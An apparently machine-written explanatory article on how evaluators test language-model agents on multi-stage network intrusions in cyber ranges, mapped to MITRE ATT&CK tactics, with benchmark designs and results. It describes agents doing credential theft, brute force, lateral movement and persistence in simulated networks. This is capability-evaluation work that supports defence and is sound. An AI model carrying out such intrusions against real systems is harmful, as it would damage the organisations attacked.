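# Testing Language-Model Agents on Multi-Stage Network Attacks Mapped to MITRE ATT&amp;CK

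## Attack stages, language-model agents and cyber ranges

Tests of language-model agents on multi-stage network attacks measure how far an AI system can carry an intrusion without a person directing each step. Evaluators build an isolated network like one a company might run, give the system a starting point and a goal, and record how much of the attack it completes. Some tests instead have the system detect an attack. Governments and AI companies run these tests to learn how much of a human attacker's work a model could take over. The names for the attack stages mostly come from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue that security professionals used long before these tests existed.

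### The ATT&CK catalogue

ATT&CK stands for Adversarial Tactics, Techniques, and Common Knowledge. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, built the first version in 2013 for its own use. According to Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018) in *MITRE ATT&CK*, researchers were staging attacks in a heavily monitored part of MITRE's corporate network to see whether defenders could detect them. The people playing attackers and defenders needed the same names for the same behaviour. MITRE released the catalogue publicly in May 2015 with 96 techniques under nine tactics. It now has separate parts for mobile devices and industrial control systems, and the part that covers company networks and cloud services is called Enterprise.

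Most ATT&CK entries are based on public reports of real intrusions, so an entry usually means that somebody has used the method on a real victim. MITRE also draws on published research into new methods when they closely resemble what attackers already do, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The catalogue may omit attacks that nobody reported publicly, and an AI system could in principle do something that no entry describes.

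The catalogue describes attacks at four levels. A tactic is the attacker's aim at a given moment. A technique is a general way of achieving that aim, and a sub-technique is a narrower version of it. A procedure is what a particular attacker did.

Collecting the names of a company's employees is a harmless example. The tactic is Reconnaissance, because the attacker wants information for planning. The technique is T1589, which MITRE's *Gather Victim Identity Information* (2020) defines broadly to include anything from email addresses to login details. It has three sub-techniques, including T1589.003, Employee Names. For procedures, MITRE's *Gather Victim Identity Information: Employee Names* (2020) lists three known groups, including Silent Librarian, which collected the names of people at the organisations it targeted. Anyone can read names off a staff page, but they help an attacker work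 out email addresses and write a believable message later. MITRE says this activity is hard to detect because much of it happens where the target organisation cannot see it, and advises defenders to look for the stages that follow.

The levels nest less neatly than the example suggests. Strom and colleagues describe tactics as "tags", and one technique can carry several. For example, attackers can use Scheduled Task/Job, which makes a computer run something at a set time, both to keep access to a machine and to gain higher permissions on it. A single procedure can also combine several techniques. A label does not establish malice, because administrators do some of the same things as intruders. They routinely look up a machine's network settings, for instance, which the catalogue lists as System Network Configuration Discovery.

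The current version is v20, released on 13 October 2026. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for that month put the Enterprise part at 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques. These are the tactics in the order in which MITRE displays them:

| Identifier | Tactic | What the attacker is trying to do |
|---|---|---|
| TA0043 | Reconnaissance | Gather information for planning the operation |
| TA0042 | Resource Development | Set up resources that will support it, such as accounts |
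| TA0001 | Initial Access | Get into the target network |
| TA0002 | Execution | Run malicious code |
| TA0003 | Persistence | Keep the foothold, the first machine or account under the attacker's control |
| TA0004 | Privilege Escalation | Gain higher-level permissions |
| TA0005 | Stealth | Hide actions or make them look like normal behaviour |
| TA0112 | Defense Impairment | Break security tools so that defenders cannot see or trust what is happening |
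| TA0006 | Credential Access | Steal account names and passwords |
| TA0007 | Discovery | Learn what the environment contains |
| TA0008 | Lateral Movement | Move from one machine to others in the network |
| TA0009 | Collection | Gather the data that matters to the goal |
| TA0011 | Command and Control | Communicate with compromised machines in order to direct them |
| TA0010 | Exfiltration | Steal the data |
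| TA0040 | Impact | Manipulate, interrupt or destroy systems and data |

Reconnaissance and Discovery both involve gathering information, but attackers use Reconnaissance to plan the operation, typically before they have any access, and Discovery to look around once they are inside. Collection and Exfiltration are also distinct, since an attacker may collect thousands of files on one machine and never get them out of the network. For each technique, MITRE also lists the kinds of data in which a defender might see it, such as network traffic.

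### Why older studies use other labels

The Enterprise matrix, MITRE's grid of tactics and techniques, had 14 tactics until MITRE released version 19 on 28 April 2026. The largest was Defense Evasion, with 47 techniques in an earlier copy of the matrix. Version 19 split it into Stealth and Defense Impairment, according to MITRE's April *Updates* (2026). Making malicious activity resemble ordinary work now falls under Stealth, and switching off a security tool falls under Defense Impairment.

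Stealth now has the identifier TA0005, which used to belong to Defense Evasion, so the same code means a broad category in a study from 2025 and a narrower one in a study from late 2026. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *ATT&CK Tactics* still shows the old pairing for version 10.1. Companies that sell detection software have faced the same problem. Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* explains how customers can find custom rules with the retired label and assign them to one of the two new tactics.

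A score for "Defense Evasion" and a score for "Stealth" measure different things, so comparing them requires examining the underlying actions. The number of Enterprise techniques also rose from 222 in v19 to 227 in v20, so a claim that a test covers some percentage of ATT&CK needs to include the version number. In October, MITRE added techniques that target or use AI, and a record of an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

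### A catalogue and a chain

MITRE states that the tactics in the table are unordered and may not all occur in a single intrusion, because an attacker's aims change along the way. An attacker who reaches a new machine will probably look around again, so Discovery can come after Lateral Movement as well as before it. An attacker who only wants to read documents may never get to Impact.

The best-known model that does have a fixed order is Lockheed Martin's kill chain. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, adapted it from American military doctrine, where a kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to assessing the effect of a strike. Their version for intrusions has seven phases:

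1. Reconnaissance: the attacker researches and selects targets.
2. Weaponization: the attacker packages malicious code in a form that can reach the victim.
3. Delivery: the package arrives, for instance as an email attachment.
4. Exploitation: the code runs, by way of a software flaw or a deceived user.
5. Installation: the attacker sets up lasting access.
6. Command and control: the compromised machine makes contact with the attacker.
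7. Actions on objectives: the attacker does what the intrusion was for.

Each phase depends on the one before it, so a defender who stops any of the seven stops the intrusion. Hutchins and colleagues illustrate this with three attempts by the same attacker over seven months. In December the defenders blocked delivery and, while examining the blocked material, found an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. In March the attacker changed the packaging and the delivery route, which got past the earlier detection, but reused the exploit, and the attempt failed again. By June the defenders had protections in place from weaponization through to command and control. Because the phases occur in order, an analyst who detects an intrusion at the fifth phase can also assume that the first four succeeded and investigate how. An ATT&CK label alone does not support this inference about earlier steps.

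For testing agents, the chain's weakness is that it separates few steps once the attacker is inside the network. Its seventh phase covers moving to further machines, collecting files and sending them out of the network, while ATT&CK has a separate tactic for each. An evaluator needs ATT&CK's finer categories to tell whether an agent got stuck while exploring the network or while trying to leave its first machine.

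The network used in a test can impose an order on the steps of an attack that ATT&CK does not. For example, if the password for the only account that can open a file server is stored on an employee's workstation, the attacker has to reach the workstation first. An attack path is a sequence of dependent steps like this, from the starting point to the goal. The evaluator takes the names of the steps from ATT&CK.

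### What an agent does

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when surrounding software, called the harness, lets it act in a loop. The model outputs an action, a tool carries it out, and the model receives the result and outputs the next action.

In a typical cycle, the model reads its instructions and a record of what has happened so far. It then writes a request for its next action, often with some reasoning. For example, it might request a scan to find which machines on this part of the network respond. The harness passes the request to a tool on a machine that the evaluator has set aside for the agent. The tool returns its output as text, such as a list of four machines. The harness adds the list to the record, and the model uses the updated record to choose which of the four to look at first.

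The run ends when the agent reaches its goal, gives up or exhausts its token budget, which limits how much text it may read and write. A token is a word or part of a word. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave models between 10 million and 100 million tokens for an attack on a simulated network. The upper limit is equivalent to several hundred long novels.

The agent sees the network only through this text. If a tool's output is ambiguous, or a password found two hundred cycles ago has dropped out of the record, the agent has to work without the missing information or find it again. This can decide the outcome of a long task, though it rarely matters much in a short one.

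### From single puzzles to whole networks

The usual way to test hacking skill, first in people and then in models, has been the capture-the-flag challenge. The organiser hides a string, the flag, behind one security weakness, and whoever submits the string has shown that they got past it. Hack The Box's *Benchmarking LLMs for cybersecurity* describes the version for AI, in which an agent receives a target, plans and carries out its attack in an isolated environment, and captures the flag. Evaluators like the format because a program can check the answer and the result is either pass or fail.

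*Cyber Ranges*, a leaflet from the US standards agency NIST, defines a cyber range as an interactive simulation of an organisation's network, systems and applications, connected to a simulated internet. The machines may be physical, virtual or a mixture, and the simulated internet can include web pages, email and background traffic. Ranges were originally used to train people, who could practise there safely and legally, and AI evaluators adopted them for much the same reasons.

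In a February 2025 talk, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained why the institute was moving from adapted public challenges to ranges of its own: the challenges were unrealistic, limited in complexity and poor at representing defensive monitoring. No model could complete the institute's expert-level challenges before April 2025, but Anthropic's Mythos Preview later succeeded on 73% of them. UK AISI argues that even expert-level challenges test one skill in isolation, whereas a real attack chains dozens of steps across many machines and separate parts of a network, and can occupy human experts for days or weeks. The institute's first attempt to test models on such attacks was The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network with a 32-step attack path. It also built a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

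*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), a collection of more than 10,000 test items, also separates capture-the-flag challenges from cyber range exercises. The models it tested scored about 70% on security knowledge but only 20–40% in multi-step contests where they had to attack and defend at the same time. Those models are now old, but the gap is still a reason not to use a high score on questions or puzzles to predict how a model will perform in a network.

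Longer attack paths are harder to complete, even when the individual steps are no harder. Suppose a path has 32 steps and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time. If the steps were independent and one failure ended the run, the agent would finish about 19% of runs (0.95^32 ≈ 0.19). At 99% per step, it would finish about 72%. Actual runs do not follow this formula. An agent can often retry a failed step, but a wrong conclusion early on can also lead it to direct much of its later effort at the wrong machine, which a test on a single puzzle would not reveal.

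In a range, the agent must also decide what to work on next. Someone solving a puzzle knows that the machine in front of them has a weakness and that finding it ends the task. In a network, most machines may be irrelevant, and a discovery on one may become useful only much later and somewhere else. The tests therefore measure whether an agent can link many dependent steps, across several machines, into one attack that reaches its goal, which a collection of solved puzzles cannot show.

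## How attack stages are turned into test tasks

ATT&CK is a catalogue of what attackers do, and it contains no tests. To test whether an agent can manage Lateral Movement, an evaluator has to set up a second machine, put an obstacle between it and the agent, and have a way to confirm that the agent reached it. Some evaluators choose a tactic first and build a task for it. Others let an agent attack a network and label its actions afterwards. "ATT&CK coverage" can therefore mean either the tactics that tasks were built to test or the tactics that the agent was seen using.

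### The forerunner: tests of security products

MITRE had already used the catalogue for several years to test the products that companies buy to detect intrusions. According to MITRE, it started the ATT&CK Evaluations because product tests varied so much in method that buyers could hardly compare the results. Vendors volunteer their products, and MITRE's staff use public reports to re-enact a known attacker's behaviour.

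Sophos, one of the vendors, counted 16 attack steps and 90 sub-steps in the 2025 round. The top grade for a sub-step was a technique-level detection, meaning that the product also identified which technique the attacker had used. Sophos earned this grade on 86 sub-steps. It also advertises 100% detection, but according to a footnote, that figure applies only to a run with a changed configuration. MITRE publishes the results but does not rank vendors. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* reports that many practitioners struggle to interpret the results because MITRE has not said which outcomes indicate a better product.

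Tests of agents borrow the idea of breaking an attack into labelled steps from MITRE's tests of detection products. MITRE's own staff carry out the attacks in those tests, so they know in advance which technique each sub-step uses. Evaluators testing an attacking agent can't be sure of this, because the agent picks the steps and may take a route that nobody planned.

### Building tasks from tactics

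The *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (2024) takes its tasks directly from version 15.1 of ATT&CK. It has 15 small challenges, each built around one technique and run in its own isolated environment. The challenges are newly written so that models could not have memorised the answers.

The agent must obtain a flag in every task, but how it does so depends on the tactic. For Lateral Movement, it must read a file on another machine. For Exfiltration, it must copy a large file over a slow connection and compute the file's hash, a short string that is correct only if the whole file arrived. For Impact, it must alter a web page in a specified way, after which a hidden service releases the flag.

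Capturing a flag is good evidence that the agent reached the goal, but weaker evidence that it used the ATT&CK technique the task is labeled with. The designers set goals without prescribing how to reach them, and they expect agents to use different methods. To credit an agent with a particular technique, an evaluator still has to read the record of the run.

Huang, Dave and colleagues (2025), in *From Capabilities to Performance*, built their test from existing practice machines, mainly from Hack The Box and a deliberately vulnerable system called Metasploitable. They divided the attack on each machine into 8 to 22 subtasks and scored each attempt at a subtask 1 or 0, so an agent that never took over the machine could still get credit for finding its open services. The subtasks ran in sequence, and what an agent learned early affected what it could do later, so a 0 near the end may reflect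 something the agent missed near the beginning.

The study sorts its subtasks into seven categories and calls them ATT&CK tactics:

| Category in the study | Examples of subtasks | Techniques the study assigns |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Scanning a network for services | T1595.002, T1592 |
| Credential Attacks | Guessing passwords for a login service | T1110, T1556 |
| Exploitation of Vulnerabilities | Using a known flaw in an outdated service | T1190, T1059, T1203 |
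| Post-Exploitation | Gaining higher permissions, moving to another machine | T1021, T1059.004, T1078 |
| Man-in-the-Middle | Intercepting a password in transit | T1557, T1557.002 |
| Web Exploitation | Finding and using a flaw in a web application | T1190, T1059.007 |
| Active Directory Attacks | Recovering stored credentials | T1003.003, T1558.003 |

Of the study's categories, only Reconnaissance is named after an ATT&CK tactic. Web Exploitation describes the kind of target, and Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions in company networks. The technique identifiers partly make up for this, but T1190 (Exploit Public-Facing Application) appears in two categories, so the categories overlap. The study also makes mistakes, such as glossing T1059.004 as PowerShell when it is ATT&CK's identifier for Unix Shell. Comparing these scores with another study's therefore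 requires checking the subtasks themselves.

### OCCULT: more than a choice of tactic

A test's tactic and task don't determine the model's role, which might be to answer a human attacker's questions or to run the attack. OCCULT, MITRE's framework for testing AI systems, requires evaluators to specify that role. *OCCULT* (Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework as a lightweight way for security experts to contribute repeatable tests that go beyond all-or-nothing exercises such as capture-the-flag.

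OCCULT places every test on three dimensions, which Cyber Security News' *MITRE Details New Framework OCCULT for Managing AI Security Threats* sets out as follows:

- The **capability area** is the part of an attack that the test concerns, in line with ATT&CK tactics such as Lateral Movement.
- The **use case** is the model's role. It can be a knowledge assistant to a person, work together with an existing attack platform, or operate on its own.
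- **Reasoning power** covers how well the model plans, perceives its environment, adjusts its actions after seeing their results, and generalises to other tasks.

The MITRE team built three tests to try out the framework and described early versions of them in a conference talk, *What Lies Beneath the Surface* (Kouremetis, Dotter and Byrne, 2024). One, TACTL, is a multiple-choice exam whose questions follow an attack on a company network. Details such as names and addresses change between sittings, so a model cannot simply remember the answers. The team classed it as a test of a knowledge assistant that needs little reasoning power.

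Another knowledge-assistant test gives the model data about an invented Active Directory network and asks it 12 questions an attacker might ask, such as which groups the most valuable accounts belong to. BloodHound, a standard tool for mapping such networks, answers the same questions, and the score depends on how much of BloodHound's answer the model reproduces.

Only the third test requires the model to take actions. It uses CyberLayer, a simulator that generates company networks, offers more than 60 actions modelled on real tools and records every event. In one scenario, the model starts on one machine and has to reach a particular neighbouring machine. The team ran each model 15 times without guidance and counted its actions, with fewer being better. They classed this test as needing medium reasoning power, with the model working alongside an attack platform.

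The capability areas match ATT&CK less closely than any other part of the scheme. In the talk, the team assigned its tests to "Targeting" and "Operational Flow", neither of which is an ATT&CK tactic. The exam follows ATT&CK much more closely because each question is labelled with techniques. Models averaged about 70%, but the team could see from the labels that they did badly on questions about Permission Groups Discovery and Brute Force, which an overall score would have hidden.

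### Labelling what the agent did

In *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, Happe and Cito (2025) ran the attacks first and labeled the tasks afterward. In each of six two-hour runs, they put an agent inside a simulated company network with three Active Directory domains and told it to gain as much control as it could. One part of the agent chose the next task, such as looking for shared folders, and another part carried it out. Professional penetration testers, who attack networks with the owner's permission to find weaknesses, then read the logs and assigned each task an ATT&CK tactic and technique.

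Happe and Cito labelled tasks rather than individual commands because the purpose of an action is often clear only from the actions around it. An agent that opens a file may be exploring the machine (Discovery), gathering data to steal (Collection) or looking for a password (Credential Access). They acknowledge that experts can be biased or inconsistent in such judgements, and had the experts discuss cases until they agreed.

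These were the ten most frequent techniques:

| Technique | Tactic | Tasks | Runs, out of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1110 Brute Force | Credential Access | 62 | 6 |
| T1135 Network Share Discovery | Discovery | 43 | 6 |
| T1558 Steal or Forge Kerberos Tickets | Credential Access | 26 | 6 |
| T1069 Permission Groups Discovery | Discovery | 19 | 5 |
| T1615 Group Policy Discovery | Discovery | 17 | 5 |
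| T1595 Active Scanning | Reconnaissance | 11 | 6 |
| T1087 Account Discovery | Discovery | 9 | 4 |
| T1003 OS Credential Dumping | Credential Access | 8 | 3 |
| T1210 Exploitation of Remote Services | Lateral Movement | 8 | 4 |
| T1552 Unsecured Credentials | Credential Access | 6 | 3 |

Credential Access and Discovery account for 190 of these 209 labels, or about 91%. The labels reflect where the agent spent its effort, including on failed attempts, and do not measure what it can do. The agent started inside the network, so it did not need Initial Access. It was given a list of possible usernames, which a real attacker would have had to collect through Reconnaissance. When the two hours were up, it had on average 6.5 promising leads that it had not yet followed. A tactic may be missing from the table because the agent could not manage it, did not need it or had no time for it, and the labels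 do not show which.

The labels also depend on the judgment of the person assigning them. The study used the label Active Scanning, which belongs to Reconnaissance, although the agent was already inside the network. For much the same action inside a network, ATT&CK has Network Service Discovery (T1046), which belongs to Discovery. A different expert could reasonably have chosen that label, and the study's top ten would then have included no Reconnaissance techniques.

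The other entry is Brute Force (T1110), the most frequent technique in the study, even though the instructions prohibited online brute-force attacks. The label is still correct because T1110 also covers trying a few likely passwords on many accounts, which the instructions allowed, and cracking stolen password hashes on the attacker's own machine. ATT&CK has separate sub-techniques for these, but Happe and Cito merged sub-techniques into their parents to make the table clearer. A defender would want them listed separately, since a company can detect wrong passwords sent to its servers but cannot see what happens on an attacker's computer.

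### One attack path in tactic names

Happe and Cito found that the sequence of the attack stayed broadly the same from run to run. Written out in tactic names, it went roughly like this:

1. **Reconnaissance.** The agent found out which machines were on the network and which services they offered.
2. **Discovery.** It looked for accounts and for shared folders that were open to guests.
3. **Credential Access.** It used what it had found to obtain the password of one account.
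4. **Discovery.** It logged in with that account and examined the network again, now with an employee's view of it.
5. **Credential Access.** It went after the credentials of further accounts.
6. **Lateral Movement.** In four of the six runs, it attacked services on other machines.

Discovery and Credential Access each appear twice in this path. The second round of Discovery was possible only because the agent had a password from the step before. A table of counts would not show this dependence. It would list two tasks each for Discovery and Credential Access and one for each of the other tactics. An agent that performed six unrelated actions with the same tactics would produce the same table.

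Labels also don't show when the agent fails to connect one finding with another. In one shared folder, the agent found a message between two employees that contained a possible password. It recognised the two names but did not match them to accounts on the network or add the possible password to its list of passwords to try. The task would get the same label if the agent had understood the clue.

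Challenges that each cover a single tactic don't test whether an agent can carry information from one stage of an attack to the next. In 3CB, the environment resets for every attempt, so an agent could pass all 15 challenges without carrying a password from one to another. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* makes the same criticism of traditional benchmarks, and UK AISI makes it of single challenges. Huang and colleagues' subtasks depend on one another, which makes their individual scores harder to interpret.

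### Tactics or techniques?

A task always involves a particular technique, because nobody can build a machine that is vulnerable to "Privilege Escalation" in general. Evaluators can still choose the level at which they report results. The fullest discussion of this choice is in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which modelled nine kinds of attack, such as ransomware against a small company, and estimated how likely an attacker is to succeed at each step.

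They considered describing the exact attack paths through one typical network and decided against it. One network cannot stand for all the networks that a given kind of attacker might target, data about specific set-ups are scarce, and the experts would have had to estimate an unmanageable number of probabilities. Murray and colleagues therefore worked mostly with tactics, and went down to techniques only under certain conditions:

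- The techniques differ in a way that matters for AI, so that different measures of a model's ability apply to them.
- The techniques are essential to the attack. Many of ATT&CK's techniques are redundant or depend heavily on context.
- Enough is known about how the attacker proceeds. For operations by the most capable states, the method of Initial Access is often unknown, and more detail would be speculation.
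- The tactic could plausibly stop the attack. If nearly every attacker succeeds at it, splitting it up adds work and barely changes the result.

When a tactic is split into techniques, its success rate has to be calculated from theirs, and the calculation depends on whether the attacker needs one technique or both. Suppose one technique works 60% of the time and another 50%, independently of each other. If the attacker needs both, the tactic succeeds 30% of the time (0.6 × 0.5). If either is enough and the attacker can try both, it succeeds 80% of the time (1 − 0.4 × 0.5). If the attacker can try only one and picks at random, it succeeds 55% of the time. Averaging the two technique scores in a benchmark amounts to assuming the last case, which may not be how the attack works.

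The tactic level also has drawbacks. Murray and colleagues asked experts for one probability per tactic to cover every use of it, although a second Lateral Movement is often easier than the first because the attacker can reuse a method that worked. They also treated each tactic as a plain success or failure, so an attacker who had mapped half the network had to be counted as one or the other at Discovery. They accepted this to keep the number of estimates manageable. People testing an agent have less reason to simplify in these ways, since they can record each attempt separately.

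The rules suggest reporting test results by technique where the differences are informative and grouping the rest. Scores on OCCULT's exam differed widely between techniques, which supports this approach. A score for a whole tactic is much harder to justify when it comes from one task. An agent that passes the single Persistence challenge in 3CB has shown only that it can keep access in one way, on one kind of machine.

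### What the tests cover

For each tactic, the next table gives an example of a checkable task from published tests. It uses the older name Defense Evasion, as the studies do. "Seldom" means that 3CB had a clear task for the tactic, but the two penetration-testing studies and OCCULT's simulator did not.

| Tactic | Technique or task | Evidence that counted as success | Example from | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
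| Reconnaissance | Scanning for services | The flag from a service that the scan revealed | 3CB | Common |
| Resource Development | Develop Capabilities (T1587): making a key and signing a program with it | A checking program accepted the signature | 3CB, under another tactic | Seldom |
| Initial Access | Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190) | A yes-or-no mark for the subtask | Huang and colleagues | Common |
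| Execution | Running code through a vulnerable service | The contents of a file on the target | 3CB | Common |
| Persistence | Setting up a way to log in again | The contents of a file, read through the new login | 3CB | Seldom |
| Privilege Escalation | Abuse Elevation Control Mechanism (T1548) | The flag, obtained with administrator permissions | 3CB | Common |
| Defense Evasion | A program that behaves differently under examination | The flag | 3CB | Seldom |
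| Credential Access | Brute Force (T1110), Steal or Forge Kerberos Tickets (T1558) | A readable password, or stolen login data that the agent used successfully | Happe and Cito | Common |
| Discovery | Finding all user accounts, including a deleted one | The flag | 3CB | Common |
| Lateral Movement | Remote Service Session Hijacking (T1563) | The contents of a file on another machine | 3CB | Common |
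| Collection | Observing a running program that leaks data | The flag, recovered from the leaked data | 3CB | Seldom |
| Command and Control | Sending instructions to a waiting receiver | The receiver returned the flag | 3CB | Seldom |
| Exfiltration | Copying a large file over a slow connection | The correct hash of the file | 3CB | Seldom |
| Impact | Altering a web page | A hidden service released the flag | 3CB | Seldom |

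Resource Development has the weakest coverage. The 3CB paper says its challenges cover all ATT&CK categories, but its list has 13 of the 14 tactics and omits this one. The discrepancy probably comes from the signing challenge, which the list puts under Defense Evasion but the results label T1587, a Resource Development technique. In most tests, the evaluators do this part themselves. Happe and Cito, for instance, gave their agent a machine with the usual attack tools already installed. Murray and colleagues sometimes set the success rate for Resource Development at 100%, reasoning that an attacker who fails at it never launches the attack.

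The Collection task in 3CB is rather unrepresentative, because observing one leaky program has little in common with going through a company's files and deciding which are worth stealing. Huang and colleagues tested intercepting traffic as a way to get passwords. ATT&CK also classes this technique as Collection, so it could loosely be counted as a second test of the tactic.

Impact is easy to leave out, because a test can stop once the agent has the access it sought. Happe and Cito counted compromised accounts but did not test what an attacker might do with them. Murray and colleagues include Impact where it adds something the other steps do not capture, such as encrypting the victim's files in a ransomware attack. Their models provide tentative evidence that AI would help attackers more with Execution, Impact and Initial Access than with the other tactics, so the lack of tests for Impact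 may matter.

3CB covers 13 of the 14 ATT&CK tactics (93%) but, by its designers' count, 14 of the 202 techniques in version 15.1 (7%). The designers withheld the four hardest challenges from publication to limit misuse and to keep some tasks out of future training data. Those four were the only challenges for Execution, Credential Access, Lateral Movement and Command and Control, so the public version covers nine tactics.

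A test that covers more ATT&CK tactics and techniques is not necessarily harder. One scenario in OCCULT's exam covers all 14 tactics and 46 techniques, more than three times as many techniques as 3CB, but a model can pass it without operating a computer. CyberLayer's task of reaching a neighbouring machine would count for only one or two tactics, but it requires the model to choose actions and deal with their results.

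Coverage figures also depend on the catalogue's version. The same 14 techniques in 3CB make up 6% of those in version 20. Now that Defense Evasion has been split, anyone updating the results must decide whether each challenge with that label tests Stealth, Defense Impairment or, like the signing challenge, something else. This is possible for 3CB because it describes every challenge, but it would not be possible for a study that published only its scores by tactic.

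## How the simulated networks are built

Until recently, few published tests used a network in which the later stages of an attack depend on the earlier ones. Happe and Cito (2025), in *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security*, reviewed 16 papers on AI hacking tools and found that all but two used single machines as targets.

In his talk on UK AISI's ranges, Ghanem described what capture-the-flag challenges leave out. A typical challenge has at most a handful of machines that can all reach one another, so an agent can find everything with a quick scan. Most challenges run only Linux, although company networks also contain Windows. They rarely include false leads or the slow exploration that a real intrusion requires, because human players would find it boring. Ghanem thinks this dull work is among the most valuable things to measure.

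### Simulation and emulation

In an abstract simulation, the network exists only as data. A program records which machines the attacker has found and which it controls. The agent picks an action from a list, and the program's rules determine what changes. *CyGym* (2025) calls simulators with no real operating systems "pure". In an emulation, real operating systems and services run on an isolated network, and the agent receives the software's actual output.

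Simulations are fast and cheap to run, which suits reinforcement learning because agents trained this way need a great many attempts. But an agent can learn the quirks of the simulator instead of the task. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 25 specialists, warns that such agents may behave unpredictably in a real network. It also criticises "magic" observations, such as a signal that a machine is compromised, which no real monitoring tool could reliably provide.

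Saika, Du and Piplai (2026), in *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, moved a trained attacker from one simulator to others without retraining it. The attacker succeeded in 99.1% of attempts in its training simulator but only 47.4% in a second one, even after the researchers matched the two simulators' states and actions. In a third, it failed every attempt until they added a component that learned to align the data, after which it succeeded in all 20. They note that simulator fidelity has no agreed measure. According to *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026), most research with defensive simulators never tests the agents anywhere else.

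A language model needs far less training on a particular network than these agents did, but a simulator still limits it to actions that the simulator's designers foresaw. The ranges in the rest of this section are emulations, in which an agent can try actions that nobody planned for.

Emulated machines are virtual machines, which each run a complete operating system, or containers, which share the core of the host's operating system and use fewer resources. Happe and Cito point out that using containers effectively rules out Windows targets. UK AISI chose virtual machines for this reason and because they make realistic monitoring easier.

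### The parts of a range

*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas et al., 2025) introduces MHBench, a set of 40 networks built to test the paper's attack software. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai et al., 2026) introduces eight networks with many irrelevant machines. *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang et al., 2026) uses AI agents to assemble a much larger collection, RangeBench. *AEGIS* (Tung, Shi et al., 2026) uses a network from CIDeX 2025, a large cyber defence exercise in Singapore.

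| Range | Networks | Machines in each | Technology | Attack path | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHBench | 40 | 22–50 | Emulated on a private cloud | Planted, usually only one | Steal key data or take over key machines |
| AgentCyberRange | 8 | 15–23 | Containers | Planted, through 3–6 machines | Take over as many machines as possible |
| RangeBench | 1,148, sharing 287 attack paths | About 7–50 | Containers | Planted, through three machines | Reach three objectives in order |
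| CIDeX 2025 | 1 | 46 | Virtual machines, mostly Windows | Worked out by experts or by AEGIS | Chosen by the operator |

**Machines and roles.** One MHBench network reproduces the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax. It has two web servers open to outsiders and 48 databases on a separate internal network. A file on one of the web servers contains the logins for all the databases, so an agent that breaks into the other server still has to get into the one with the file. Public reports do not say what else was in the real file. Singer and colleagues assumed that it held only database logins, but the real attackers may have had to sort through other data.

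**Segments and reachability.** A segment is a part of the network whose machines can reach one another directly. In AgentCyberRange, only a few machines belong to two segments, and the agent has to take over one of them to move deeper into the network. MHBench's generated networks are more permissive, allowing all traffic in both directions between connected segments.

A network's layout can affect an attack more than its number of machines. Two of MHBench's networks have 25 machines each, all holding valuable data. In one, each machine contains a login for another, so the agent has to take them over in sequence. In the other, every machine has a flaw that allows a direct takeover, so the agent can attack them in almost any order.

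The planted weaknesses are mostly publicly known software flaws and configuration mistakes, such as passwords in readable files. Singer and colleagues designed ten of their networks by hand and wrote a program to generate the other 30. The program creates two to four segments with 7 to 15 machines each, connects them at random and marks 30% of the internal machines as goals. It then creates a path from the attacker to each goal and assigns a suitable weakness to every step. A separate check confirms that each goal is reachable.

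**Starting access.** In all four designs in the table, the agent starts outside the network. UK AISI's ranges, as Ghanem described them, assume the attacker is already inside, because there are many ways to get in and the institute was more interested in what happens next. An agent that fails in one of those ranges therefore did not fail at Initial Access.

An attack leaves files behind, changes settings and sometimes crashes services. Evaluators have to undo these changes, or the next agent will face a different network. The software that runs AgentCyberRange gives each attempt its own copy of the range and cleans up afterwards. Some machines in the range also restart during a run, and the agent loses access to them unless it has set up a way back in. These restarts test Persistence, which few earlier studies did.

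### Decoys

AgentCyberRange has 156 internal machines. Of these, 43 lie on attack paths and 113 are decoys, which are machines that play no part in the planned attack, including those that run ordinary supporting services. Some ranges also have honeypots, which are traps meant to attract intruders and reveal them to defenders.

In one range of 15 machines, the attack path leads through a publishing site, the company wiki, a code repository, a file manager and a server that builds software. The other ten are decoys. A human expert would look at what each machine offers and decide which to try first. Liu and colleagues found that agents often lacked this judgement and spent many steps on machines with no usable weakness.

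To measure how the extra machines affect an agent's performance, an evaluator has to run the same attack with and without them. Jiang and colleagues placed each of their 287 attack paths in four networks, with about 7, 12, 31 and 50 visible machines. The success rates of the four models they tested were about 10 percentage points lower in the largest network than in the smallest. The success rate of Kimi-K3, the best of them, fell from 60.8% to 50.2%, and its median number of tool calls rose from 104 to 177.

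The time limit may explain part of the drop. Runs were limited to one hour, and two of the models had median times of about an hour in the largest networks. With more time, they might have worked through the irrelevant machines and finished. The experiment shows that decoys slow an attack, but it is weaker evidence that they make an attack impossible.

### What the agent is told

An agent that fails may not have understood the layout, may have missed a weakness or may have found it and been unable to use it. AgentCyberRange helps to separate these explanations by running the same attacks with different amounts of information. These are the levels for attacks on its internal networks, with the results of GPT-5.5, the most successful model in the study:

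| Level | What the agent receives | Average success rate of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The addresses of the entry points | 31.7% |
| 1 | Also a map of the network, including the machines that connect segments | 32.5% |
| 2 | Also specific weaknesses, such as known flaws or the location of leaked passwords | 46.3% |

Level 1 differs from Level 0 by giving the agent a map, but the best-of-three results, averaged over all six systems in the study, did not improve. They then rose by 13.4 points from Level 1 to Level 2. Finding the weaknesses was therefore a bigger obstacle than finding the machines. At Level 2 the agent already knows where to look, so the remaining failures mostly concern carrying out the attack and linking its steps.

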